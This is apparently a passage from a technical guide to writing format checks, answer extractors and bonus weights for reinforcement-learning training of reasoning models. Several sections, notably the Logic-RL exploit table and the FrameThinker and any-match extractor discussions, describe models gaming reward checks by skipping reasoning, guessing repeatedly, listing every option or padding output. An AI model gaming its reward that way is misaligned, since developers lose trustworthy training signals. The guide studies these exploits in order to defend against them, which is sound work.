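2. The model continues from there. Asked for 1 + 1, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote a few lines of reasoning, a closing think tag and a solution with 2 in a box. It had no reason to write another opening tag.
3. The training software separates the prompt from the completion (the text the model generated) and passes only the completion to the format check.
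4. The check looks for an opening think tag at the start, doesn't find one and returns 0.

Because every rollout scores 0, the format reward has no effect on training, and its curve stays flat at zero, as it would if the model were ignoring the format instructions. If the accuracy reward depends on passing the format check, the model receives no reward at all.

The check worked as specified. In *test rewards*, a copy of the tests for Hugging Face's training library TRL, the expected score is also 0 when an output has a closing think tag but no opening one.

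A check that counts tags can fail less obviously when the prompt prefills the opening tag. *SATQuest* (2025) prints a version adapted from Open-R1 that gives 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. A perfect completion scores only 0.75 because it doesn't contain the prefilled tag. Writing the opening tag again unnecessarily raises the score to 1, so GRPO would favour the duplicate.

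The maintainers discussed several remedies:

- **Add the tag back before checking.** One of them posted a function that puts an opening think tag in front of each completion and then applies the pattern. This is the smallest change, but it is only right for templates that prefill the tag.
- **Change the chat template.** If the template no longer supplies the tag, the model has to write it. The drawback, according to one comment, is that a fine-tuned model without the prefill typically goes back to the format of the instruction-tuned model it came from.
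- **Start the assistant's message with the tag.** A setting called `continue_final_message` lets the developer supply the opening tag as the beginning of the reply, without editing the template. The check still has to see that tag along with the completion.
- **Drop the reward.** lewtun concluded that the distilled models probably didn't need it.

Open-R1 eventually let users set their own chat template. Fixing only the opening tag would have left two other mismatches. The check also required answer tags, which the distilled models don't naturally write. DeepSeek's template also deletes everything up to the closing think tag when it renders a finished conversation, so the reasoning is missing if the check runs on the rendered text.

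Prefilled tags are common. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) prints templates for R1-style and Nemotron models, and both end with a prefilled tag. SambaNova's *Behavior of ‹think› Tag in QwQ-32B Model Responses* describes the same missing tag in QwQ-32B, whose template adds it to prevent empty thinking sections. Templates can differ even within a model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four sizes of one model with thinking turned off, and found that only the templates for the two larger sizes added an empty thought block to the prompt. It checked every prompt before evaluation by converting it to tokens and back. Printing one finished prompt and one raw completion would also have revealed the Open-R1 problem.

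### How much the template changes an untrained model's score

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the effect of the template before any reinforcement learning. They tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with the R1 template, with the Qwen-Math template (chat markers and a request for a boxed answer), with the question alone, and with four worked examples, the traditional method. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the average covers five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

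| Prompt | 1.5B, average | 1.5B, MATH500 | 7B, average | 7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 50.4 | 23.8 | 61.6 |

A few lines of prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 38.2% to zero. These figures don't show how often it followed the layout, so it may have stopped solving the problems, or the grader may have failed to find its answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the question alone works best.

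Other base models do need a template. Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered, even without a template. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, answered least often without one. The R1 template suited the model DeepSeek wrote it for, but that is a weak reason to use it with a different model.

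Reinforcement learning can recover much of the performance lost to a poorly matched template. Liu and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three templates, and all reached roughly 40% given a suitable set of training questions. With the R1 template, performance leveled off lower when the question set was narrow. With the Qwen-Math template, about 8,000 grade-school problems gave the best final result. A poor match therefore requires more training steps and makes the choice of questions matter more.

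The first words of the response can matter as much as the prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, set only the first two tokens of a base model's response. Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's later pretraining data. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, "Chicken" became an effective opening too.

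They didn't test think tags, but a prefilled think tag is also a fixed opening. It may well help a model whose training data contains reasoning after such a tag, and do little for a model that has rarely seen one.

The template supplied with a model may not be the best one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models lost significant accuracy when prompts departed from the structure used in their training. But *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with a one-shot prompt, and found that applying each model's own chat template lowered accuracy on all six. The worked example in that prompt may have made the template unnecessary.

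### Training on several formats at once

All of this assumes one template per training run. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, argue that a single fixed format is itself a problem, because the model overfits to one prompt and its reward, and training becomes unstable. They split the average update for template $k$ into two parts:

$$G_k = G_{\text{shared}} + \xi_k$$

$G_{\text{shared}}$ improves mathematical reasoning under any template, while $\xi_k$ reflects the wording, layout and format reward of template $k$. With one template, $\xi_k$ points in the same direction at every step. Averaging over many templates should partly cancel these template-specific terms if they point in different directions.

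Lu and colleagues used 13 templates for two of their models and 35 for a third. Some specify think and answer tags, some specify free-form reasoning, and some begin the response with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". The set of 13 also includes templates that require a separate checking section. Each training question gets a random template, and all eight rollouts in its group share it, so GRPO never compares outputs generated under different instructions.

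Each template has its own format reward, worth up to 1, in addition to an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct boxed answer. A typical tagged template gives 0.25 for each of its four tags. Its prefilled version gives one third for each of the remaining three tags, which avoids the Open-R1 problem. Most free-form templates give every response a format reward of 1, which cancels out within the group.

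*PrAg-PO* trained models on 8,523 mathematics problems and tested each model with its default template. The table gives the percentage of all test questions answered correctly at the best checkpoint. DAPO is a GRPO variant with looser clipping and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. *PrAg-PO* makes the same changes, so DAPO is a fairer comparison than GRPO.

| Starting model | GRPO | DAPO | *PrAg-PO* |
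|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

The gains over DAPO are between 1 and 5 points. Lu and colleagues selected checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, and a longer run offers more checkpoints to choose from. They repeated the evaluations but report no repeated training runs, so the smallest gain could easily be noise. The difference in stability looks larger. The comparison runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with mixed templates was still improving after 2,000 steps.

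The format rewards seem to matter here. When Lu and colleagues kept the 13 templates but rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form reasoning. Its accuracy stayed lower, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. In this design the format reward keeps the formats distinct, which is a better reason to use it than teaching a model one set of tags it would learn anyway.

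The experiments cover only mathematics and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A developer whose product needs one layout can reasonably start with one template and try several if long training runs keep collapsing.

### Comparing templates before training

The compliance test that helps decide whether to add a format reward can also compare templates. It takes little computing power next to a training run:

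1. Pick two or three candidates, such as the bare question with a request for a box, the model's own chat template, and a tagged template with the opening tag prefilled.
2. Print a finished prompt for each, look at exactly where it stops, and adjust the format check if it ends with a tag.
3. Run the test under every template with the same questions, sampling settings and length limit.
4. Record how many responses follow the layout, how many are correct wherever the answer appears, and how many are both.

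The last count matters most if a response must be both correct and well formed to earn any reward. Suppose a model follows the layout 95% of the time and answers correctly 20% of the time under template A, but follows the layout 30% of the time and answers correctly 40% of the time under template B. If layout and correctness are independent, 19% of responses meet both requirements under A and 12% under B. About 81% of groups of eight responses would then contain at least one success under A, compared with 64% under B, even though the model answers correctly twice as often under B. If the developer can drop the layout requirement, B becomes the better choice, with at least one correct answer in about 98% of groups.

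Developers who have no reference answers can use agreement between responses as a substitute for accuracy. For each opening, Wang, Dravid and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems. They discarded any opening that raised the share of missing answers by more than 10 points, then kept the one whose final answers agreed most. On Olmo-3-7B, the opening chosen this way was within 1.1 points of the best of 500. Reference answers are still the better choice when they are available, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer and the method was tested only on openings, not whole templates.

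## Writing the check for missing, repeated and misplaced tags

After choosing a layout and a template, the developer writes the format check, the program that reads each output and decides its format reward. The check may be only a few lines long, but training reinforces any output that passes, including ones the developer didn't anticipate. The answer extractor needs even more care, because an output that exploits a loophole there gets the full accuracy reward, not just the format reward.

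### Three ways to check the tags

In the code below, `TO` and `TC` hold the opening and closing think tags, and `AO` and `AC` hold the opening and closing answer tags.

```python
import re

def search_check(out):
    pattern = rf"{TO}.*?{TC}.*?{AO}.*?{AC}"
    return float(re.search(pattern, out, re.DOTALL) is not None)

def whole_check(out):
    pattern = rf"{TO}.*?{TC}\s*{AO}.*?{AC}"
    return float(re.fullmatch(pattern, out.strip(), re.DOTALL) is not None)

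def count_check(out):
    return sum(out.count(tag) == 1 for tag in (TO, TC, AO, AC)) / 4
```

The first two functions use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. `.*?` matches any text, including none. The `DOTALL` flag lets it match across line breaks, which long reasoning nearly always contains. `\s*` matches only spaces and line breaks, if any.

- **Pattern search** (`search_check`) passes an output if the four tags appear in order anywhere in it, with any text before, between or after them.
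- **A whole-output match** (`whole_check`) passes an output only if the pattern accounts for all of it, from the first character to the last.
- **Tag counting** (`count_check`) ignores order and gives 0.25 for each tag that appears exactly once.

The table scores seven outputs for the question 12 × 13, where `w` stands for some working.

| Output | Written out | Search | Whole match | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
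| Well formed | `TO w TC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two answer sections | `TO w TC AO 146 AC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning inside the answer section | `TO w TC AO 120 + 36 = 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking after the answer | `AO 156 AC TO w TC` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More thinking, then a second answer | `TO w TC AO 146 AC TO w TC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text after the last tag | `TO w TC AO 156 AC blah` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
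| Unclosed think tag | `TO w AO 156 AC` | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The whole-output match accepts an output with two answer sections. The question mark in `.*?` makes the wildcard lazy, so the regular-expression engine tries the shortest text first, but this doesn't change which outputs can match. In the second output, the wildcard after `AO` first stops at 146, where the pattern finds a closing answer tag. The output hasn't ended there, so that attempt fails and the engine tries longer text. When the wildcard covers `146 AC AO 156`, the last closing tag falls at the end of the output and the match succeeds.

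The pattern in Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* has the same gap. It is anchored to the start and end of the output, but each section has a lazy wildcard, so the wildcard in the first answer section can also match a second one. The pattern also requires line breaks around some of the tags, and that kind of detail kept Open-R1's model from learning its layout.

Counting tags catches a repeated answer section because the second section adds another pair of tags, regardless of where the wildcard match ends. But counting alone gives full marks to outputs that put the answer before the thinking or add text after the last tag. A check that requires both a whole-output match and exactly one of each tag accepts only two outputs in the table, the well-formed one and the one with reasoning inside the answer section.

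No rule about tags can reject that last output, because its tags are all in the right places. If the answers are short, the developer can require the answer section to contain only a single number or option letter. This isn't possible if the answer section is supposed to hold a written solution, as in DeepSeek-R1.

Exact counting can also fail a good output. The template names the tags, and a model may repeat one while planning its response, for instance by writing that the result goes between answer tags. These failures are probably worth accepting, since a stray tag can also mislead the extractor, but the developer should read some of them to see how common this is. The count should cover only the layout's own tags. Hugging Face's TRL tests, in *test rewards*, include a case where the reasoning contains an unrelated tag and the output should still pass.

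### Text after the last tag

Trailing text may look like the most harmless fault in the table. In one large training run it was the most damaging.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero RL to base models with up to a trillion parameters and compared two formats on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model. The first format required only think tags, followed by the answer as free text. The second required both think and answer tags, and the model had to produce its end-of-sequence token, which ends the output, after the closing answer tag.

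With the think-only format, outputs grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model kept adding garbled text after its answer instead of stopping. This didn't happen with the stricter format, which they used in every later stage of training.

The think-only check gave the same reward with or without the garbled text, so the reward didn't discourage it. When garbled text follows a correct answer, GRPO also reinforces both. Tang and colleagues' first training stage summed the loss over tokens without dividing by the output's length, which gives long correct outputs larger updates. If the comparison used that setting, the garbled text probably grew faster than in other setups.

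The two formats differ in both the answer tags and the required stop, and Tang and colleagues didn't test these separately. The stop is more likely to have fixed the problem, because requiring answer tags wouldn't have prevented it under a pattern search, which ignores everything after the closing tag. The comparison also consists of only one pair of training curves on one model, but the garbled text is a clear enough failure that noise is unlikely to explain it.

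Tang and colleagues write that only properly terminated rollouts received any credit. But their formula adds an accuracy reward of 0 or 1 to a format reward of 0 or 1, so a correct rollout that never stopped could still have earned 1. Anyone copying the rule has to choose between the written description and the formula.

Checking the stop reason reported by the sampling software is safer than looking for the end-of-sequence token, which decoding often removes. The stop reason shows whether the model ended the output itself or hit the length limit.

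### What repeated answers earn

Whether a second answer section increases the reward depends mostly on the answer extractor. Suppose a question has four options, and a model that can only guess writes one answer section for each. The table gives the average accuracy reward for this and for a single guess.

| Extractor | All four options | One guess |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching answer counts | 1 | 1/4 |
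| Only the first answer counts | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the last answer counts | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Exactly one answer, or no reward | 0 | 1/4 |

If the checker gives credit when any answer matches, listing every option earns more reward on average than guessing, and more than reasoning unless the reasoning is always right. In a GRPO group with one list and three wrong guesses, the list gets the same large advantage as a single correct answer would. The training reward would then rise towards its maximum as the model learned to list the options instead of choosing one.

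Counting only the last answer removes the benefit of listing several answers but doesn't discourage it. It also lets a model correct itself, so an output that answers 146 and then 156 earns the reward if 156 is correct. A check that requires exactly one answer gives that output no reward. This usually matters little, because the model can make its corrections in the thinking section.

A developer can implement the any-match rule by accident. If the extractor reuses the whole-output pattern and returns everything the answer wildcard matched, an output with four answer sections, one for each option, yields one string containing all four options. If the grader then only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in that string, it marks every such output correct.

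The strict rule is easy to write. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that failed and how he fixed them, prints an extractor for boxed answers that works in three steps:

1. It finds every place where a box opens, and returns nothing unless there is exactly one.
2. It reads forward from there, adding one for each opening brace and subtracting one for each closing brace, until it reaches the brace that closes the box.
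3. It returns the contents, or nothing if the box is empty or never closes.

Counting braces matters for answers such as fractions, which contain braces themselves. The sample extractor in Mintlify's *think parser*, a documentation page for the `verifiers` library, stops at the first closing brace, so it would cut `\boxed{\frac{1}{3}}` down to `\frac{1`. It also takes the first box it finds. If there is no box, it returns the whole text, and a loose comparison could again find the right answer somewhere in the working.

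Two extractors that both require exactly one box can still return different results. Code from the training platform Oumi, written for a letter-counting task, counts only boxes that contain a whole number. If an output has one box with a number and another with a word, Oumi's extractor returns the number and Verma's returns nothing. Verma's also returns nothing if a model boxes an intermediate result while thinking and then boxes its final answer, so the extractor should receive only the text after the closing think tag.

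Verma warns against a fallback that takes the last number in the output when there is no box, because it finds an answer in nearly every output, but often the wrong one. In one of his evaluations, the limit was 512 tokens, and the model used them all on thinking before it reached the box. The fallback picked up an intermediate number, and the trained model looked broken. The trained model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the base model, when he turned thinking off, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and accepted only boxed answers. On 200 questions, that 1-point gain is well within sampling error. He changed several settings at once, so the fallback was only part of the problem, but an extractor that returned nothing when there was no box would have exposed the truncation.

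After extraction, Verma compares answers by value, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a similar accuracy function, which compares parsed mathematics when possible and normalised text otherwise. A program that compares raw strings marks correct answers wrong if they are written differently from the reference, which pushes the model towards one way of writing them.

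### The exploits in Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues give the fullest published list of ways to get around a format check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles where it has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. A puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers.

The model kept finding ways to exploit their loose early checks, so they read its outputs and tightened the rules until they considered the system nearly impossible to exploit. They describe the exploits and some of the final rules separately, so the pairing below is inferred from what each rule would reject.

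| Exploit | Rule that rejects it | Visible from the tags alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with no thinking section | Each tag exactly once | Yes |
| Reasoning inside the answer section | Conclusion in an extractable form | No |
| Guessing repeatedly without reasoning | Each tag exactly once, or genuine reasoning | Only if each guess has its own tags |
| Adding irrelevant text to the answer | Readable, extractable conclusion | Only if the text is outside the tags |
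| Arranging a correct answer so that the extractor can't read it | Conclusion in an extractable form | No |
| Going back to thinking after answering | Each tag exactly once and in order | Yes |
| Repeating the question or a placeholder instead of reasoning | Genuine reasoning | No |

Tag rules fully cover only two of the seven. The rules about the conclusion belong in the extractor, and they are easy to enforce for these puzzles because the prompt specifies how to list the characters. Checking for genuine reasoning is much harder to program, and Xie and colleagues don't explain how they did it.

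An unreadable correct answer is more of a mistake than an exploit, since the model gains nothing from it. Xie and colleagues still score it half a point below a readable wrong answer. They give 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a readable but wrong one, and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. The penalty in *SimpleRL-Zoo* also ranked a correct answer in the wrong form below a wrong one, but here the difference is only that half point.

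With the final rules, the model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. Xie and colleagues don't report how often each exploit occurred or show a matching run with the looser rules, so we don't know how much the stricter check contributed to the gain. Their list of exploits is still useful because a model used each one.

### How published checks compare

Many developers start from a function in a library. The one in TRL, `think_format_reward`, returns 1 or 0, and as Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* explains, it checks only that think tags enclose the reasoning. Documentation hosted by Mintlify prints its pattern, which in the notation used here is:

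```python
rf"^{TO}(?!.*{TO})(.*?){TC}.*$"
```

The part that begins with `?!` rejects the output if another opening think tag appears later. The pattern has no similar check for the closing tag, and the final `.*` accepts any text after the thinking section. An output can therefore pass with several answer sections, no answer, or the kind of garbled ending that *Ring-Zero*'s think-only format allowed.

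TRL's companion accuracy function, `reasoning_accuracy_reward`, reads only the text after the last closing think tag and gives 0 if there is no such tag, so a boxed answer in an unfinished thinking section gets no reward. An output that ends with an extra closing think tag passes the format check but leaves the accuracy function no text to read.

*Saliency-R1* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) uses a much stricter rule. Its model describes the most noticeable objects in an image, and a second program draws outlines from those descriptions, so malformed output breaks the system. An output earns 0.5 for having exactly one well-formed thinking section and one well-formed answer section, with no nesting or truncation. It earns another 0.5 if the answer section follows the required syntax for object descriptions. This second test would catch reasoning inside the answer section, which checking the tags alone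 cannot do. The rule as written doesn't cover the order of the sections or text outside them.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, use a soft check instead. Their model watches a film clip and speaks as one of the characters, in three sections for what it perceives, what it thinks and what it says. The score has three parts:

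- Each of the six tags adds 0.5 if it appears exactly once and subtracts 0.5 otherwise.
- The correct order of sections adds 1.
- Starting with the first required tag adds 0.5, and so does ending with the last one. Each failure subtracts 1.

A perfect output scores 5 and the worst possible output scores −5. The next table applies the three published rules to the seven outputs from earlier. For the video model's rule, each output also starts with a correct perception section. The *Saliency-R1* column covers only the 0.5 for structure.

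| Output | TRL | *Saliency-R1*, structure | Video role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Two answer sections | 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Reasoning inside the answer section | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Thinking after the answer | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| More thinking, then a second answer | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Text after the last tag | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Unclosed think tag | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two rows have two possible scores because the paper describes the order test only in words, so an implementation could accept or reject repeated sections.

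The graded score helps early in training because it separates an output with one missing tag from an output with no tags at all, which a strict check scores the same. This may be part of why a soft check led to faster learning in *Search-P1*. But malformed outputs keep most of their score. An output with trailing text, the fault that ruined *Ring-Zero*'s think-only run, loses only 1.5 of the 10 points between the best and worst scores.

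Partial credit can also be too loose to teach a layout. Reward code in PyTorch's documentation gives any non-empty wrong answer a format reward and scores the thinking section by whether it contains any text.

A reasonable compromise is to give partial credit for the layout if the model needs it, but keep the extractor strict from the start. A malformed output can then receive part of a small bonus, but an output with more than one answer can never receive the accuracy reward. If a model seldom writes one clean answer section, a strict extractor would reject most of its correct answers, so the model needs a simpler layout first.

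### A strict check and its test strings

The following functions combine the rules above. `finished` is true if the model ended the output itself and false if it hit the length limit.

```python
def strict_check(out, finished):
    out = out.strip()
    tags = (TO, TC, AO, AC)
    if not finished or any(out.count(t) != 1 for t in tags):
        return 0.0
    a, b, c, d = (out.index(t) for t in tags)
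    gap = out[b + len(TC):c].strip()
    return float(a == 0 and b < c < d and not gap
                 and d + len(AC) == len(out))

def extract_answer(out):
    if any(out.count(t) != 1 for t in (TC, AO, AC)):
        return None
    if not out.index(TC) < out.index(AO) < out.index(AC):
        return None
    return out.split(AO)[1].split(AC)[0].strip() or None
```

The format check counts the tags and then compares their positions, without using wildcards. The extractor doesn't require the opening think tag, so a correct answer still counts if only that tag is missing.

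Before training, the developer should run a fixed set of test strings through the actual reward program. TRL's tests are a good model, with five outputs that must pass and nine that must fail, including nested think tags, a second thinking section and an opening tag in the middle of a sentence. They don't test answer tags, because TRL's function ignores them, so a format with both thinking and answer sections needs more test strings.

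| Test string | Format reward | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| `TO w TC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 156 |
| The same, with line breaks around every tag | 1 | 156 |
| The same, with an unrelated tag in the working | 1 | 156 |
| The same, but stopped by the length limit | 0 | 156 |
| `w TC AO 156 AC` | 0, or 1 if the template prefills the opening tag | 156 |
| `TO w AO 156 AC` | 0 | None |
| `TO w TC 156` | 0 | None |
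| `TO w TC AO 156` | 0 | None |
| `TO w TC AO AC` | 1 | None |
| `TO w TC AO 156 AC AO 156 AC` | 0 | None |
| `TO w TC AO 146 AC AO 156 AC` | 0 | None |
| `TO w TC AO 146 AC TO w TC AO 156 AC` | 0 | None |
| `TO w TC TC AO 156 AC` | 0 | None |
| `TO w AO 156 AC TC` | 0 | None |
| `AO 156 AC TO w TC` | 0 | None |
| `TO w TC so AO 156 AC` | 0 | 156 |
| `TO w TC AO 156 AC blah` | 0 | 156 |
| `TO w TC AO 120 + 36 = 156 AC` | 1 | The whole equation, which the answer comparison should reject |
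| `TO TC AO 156 AC` | 1 here and in TRL's tests, but a developer may want 0 | 156 |

If the template prefills the opening tag and the developer has to add it back before the check, the set should include one string in which the model has written the tag again. For a multiple-choice task, the set also needs an output that lists every option inside a single answer section. `extract_answer` would return the whole list, so the comparison has to reject it.

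Even when each score is as expected, the total can favor the wrong output, so it helps to print the total reward for each string as well. None of the altered outputs should earn more than the first one. Any strange output that earns a high reward during training can be added as a new test, which is roughly how Xie and colleagues arrived at their rules.

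## Setting the size of the bonus and reading the training curves

Once the format check works, the developer must decide how large a bonus to give for passing it. The accuracy reward is usually 1 for a correct answer, and the bonus is usually between 0.1 and 1. With GRPO, a smaller bonus often has exactly the same effect as a larger one, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. It often matters more whether a wrong answer can earn the bonus, and whether a correct answer without the tags still earns the accuracy reward.

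### The arithmetic for a group of eight

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a well-formed output earns a bonus of $w$, and the developer adds the two. In one group, all eight rollouts are wrong and four of them are well formed. Four earn $w$ and four earn 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both $w/2$, and the advantages are

$$\frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - w/2}{w/2} = -1$$

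The $w$ cancels, so a bonus of 0.01 pushes the model towards the tags as hard as a bonus of 1. If only one of the eight wrong answers is well formed, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer gets when every rollout has the same layout. So on questions the model can't yet solve, the push towards the tags is as strong as the push towards a right answer would be.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation. The advantages in this group are then $+w/2$ and $-w/2$, or ±0.05 for a bonus of 0.1, so a smaller bonus does give a weaker signal.

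In a second group, one rollout is correct but has no tags, and the other seven are wrong but well formed. With $w = 1$, all eight earn a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from its only correct answer. With $w = 0.1$, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. With $w = 0.9$, the advantages are the same, because the group has only two distinct reward totals and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. If $w$ is above 1, the signs flip and the update makes the correct answer less probable.

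This second case assumes that the answer extractor works without the tags. The extractor in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) does, because it strips the tags and reads the last box in the output. If the extractor needs the tags, the correct rollout earns 0 while the seven wrong ones earn $w$, and the correct rollout's advantage is −2.65 for any positive bonus. So a small bonus protects correct answers only if the accuracy reward doesn't depend on the same tags.

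If all eight rollouts are well formed, the bonus cancels, with or without the division.

The bonus size has a gradual effect only when a group contains more than two different total rewards. The next table shows the GRPO advantages in a group with two correct rollouts, one of them well formed, and six wrong ones, three of them well formed.

| Rollout | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
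| Correct, well formed | +1.84 | +2.00 | +1.89 |
| Correct, malformed | +1.61 | +1.00 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, well formed (three) | −0.46 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, malformed (three) | −0.69 | −1.00 | −1.13 |

With a bonus of 0.1, correctness determines the sign of every advantage, but a bonus of 1 rewards a wrong answer with tags as much as a correct answer without them.

Only the ratio of the bonus to the accuracy reward, $w$, matters here, so published weights need converting before comparison. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) multiplies accuracy by 0.9 and format by 0.1, which gives $w = 0.11$. The stated aim is to put correctness first while keeping a small incentive for parseable output. In the search experiments by Jin and colleagues, a $\lambda_f$ of 0.2 corresponds to $w = 0.25$, and 0.4 to $w = 0.67$.

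When a format score with penalties is added to the accuracy reward, the accuracy reward has to exceed the difference between the best and worst format scores to keep every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. *Structure Over Scale* gives 0.375 for a valid closing think tag and 0.375 for text after the reasoning. It subtracts 0.6 for an empty thinking section and 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags. The paper says the maximum bonus of 0.75 stays below the accuracy reward of 1 to prevent reward hacking. But if the two rewards are simply added, a wrong answer in a perfect layout earns 0.75, while a correct boxed answer with no tags earns at most $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The best and worst format scores differ by at least 1.05 here, so the accuracy reward would have to be larger than that.

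### When the bonus makes guessing pay

A model can approach a problem in different ways, and some of these break the layout more often than others. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the layout and the answer as separate properties of a finished rollout.

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames spread across the video. Before answering, it can request more frames from a chosen stretch or ask for the frame number at a given time. It writes each request between action tags. If it writes a request incorrectly, the attempt ends and earns no reward.

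With a format reward, the model quickly stopped making requests. He et al. explain that when the format reward is about as large as the accuracy reward, answering immediately is a safe way to earn the format reward, even if the answer is a random guess. A request risks a format error and a reward of zero. The model stopped making requests even though it had already learned how to write them from fine-tuning on 2,392 examples of the action syntax.

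A made-up case shows how small a bonus can cause this. A safe guess is always well formed and is right 25% of the time. A riskier route, which examines more frames, stays well formed 50% of the time and is then right 60% of the time. If it breaks, it earns nothing. The average rewards are

$$\text{guess: } 0.25 + w \qquad\qquad \text{risky route: } 0.5\,(0.6 + w) = 0.30 + 0.5w$$

Without a bonus, the risky route earns an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the guess. The two are equal at $w = 0.1$, and above that the guess earns more. At $w = 1$, the guess earns 1.25 and the risky route earns 0.80. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so when a group contains both kinds, the kind with the higher average reward will usually become more likely.

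More generally, suppose the risky route stays well formed with probability $c$ and is then right with probability $a$, while the guess is right with probability $g$. The guess wins when

$$w > \frac{ca - g}{1 - c}$$

If the model learns to keep the risky route well formed 90% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 2.9, and almost any bonus is safe. The danger is therefore greatest early in training, and a model that drops the risky route then never gets the practice needed to make it reliable. If the route stays well formed only 40% of the time, guessing earns more reward on average even with no bonus, so removing the format reward won't help. The developer has to make the layout easier or fine-tune for longer.

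He and colleagues dropped the format reward because a malformed request already forfeits the accuracy reward. Their plot of how often the model used actions with and without the format reward supports their account of a large bonus, but it doesn't show whether a bonus of 0.05 would have had the same effect. A developer can estimate the three quantities in the formula from a few hundred sampled outputs, which gives a better upper limit on the bonus for a particular task than a number copied from another paper.

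This risk is lower in most single-answer mathematics tasks, because longer reasoning doesn't usually require more tags. But longer reasoning can hit the length limit before the closing tags, so a large bonus can still favour a short guess.

### Adding the bonus, gating it, or requiring the layout

A developer can add the format bonus to the accuracy reward, give the bonus only when the answer is correct, or give zero reward to any malformed output. The table shows the rewards under each rule when a correct, well-formed output scores about 1 and the format part is worth 0.1. The last two rows apply each rule to the guess and the risky route from the example above.

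| | Added | Paid only if correct | Nothing for malformed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formed | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Correct, malformed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for the guess | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| Average for the risky route | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

DeepSeek used the **adding** rule. Of the three, only this one rewards the layout when the answer is wrong and also rewards correct answers without tags. Its weakness is that the model can collect the bonus without solving anything.

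**Gating on correctness** means that a wrong answer gets no format bonus. Verma recommends it for runs where format improves but accuracy doesn't, and describes it as multiplying the format term in instead of adding it. With $a$ for accuracy and $f$ for format, each 0 or 1, the reward $a(1 + wf)$ gives the middle column of the table. The plain product $af$ gives nothing to a correct answer without tags, as Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor does.

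Under the gated rule, the risky route has a higher average reward than the guess at any bonus size, because the bonus multiplies both averages by the same factor. But a group with no correct answers provides no training signal for the layout, so a model that solves few questions will learn the tags slowly. On questions it always solves, the layout signal is as strong as before, since rollouts earning $1 + w$ and 1 still differ and GRPO amplifies the difference. Gating also needs an extractor that works without the tags. Otherwise every answer that counts as correct is already well formed, and the bonus only rescales the accuracy reward.

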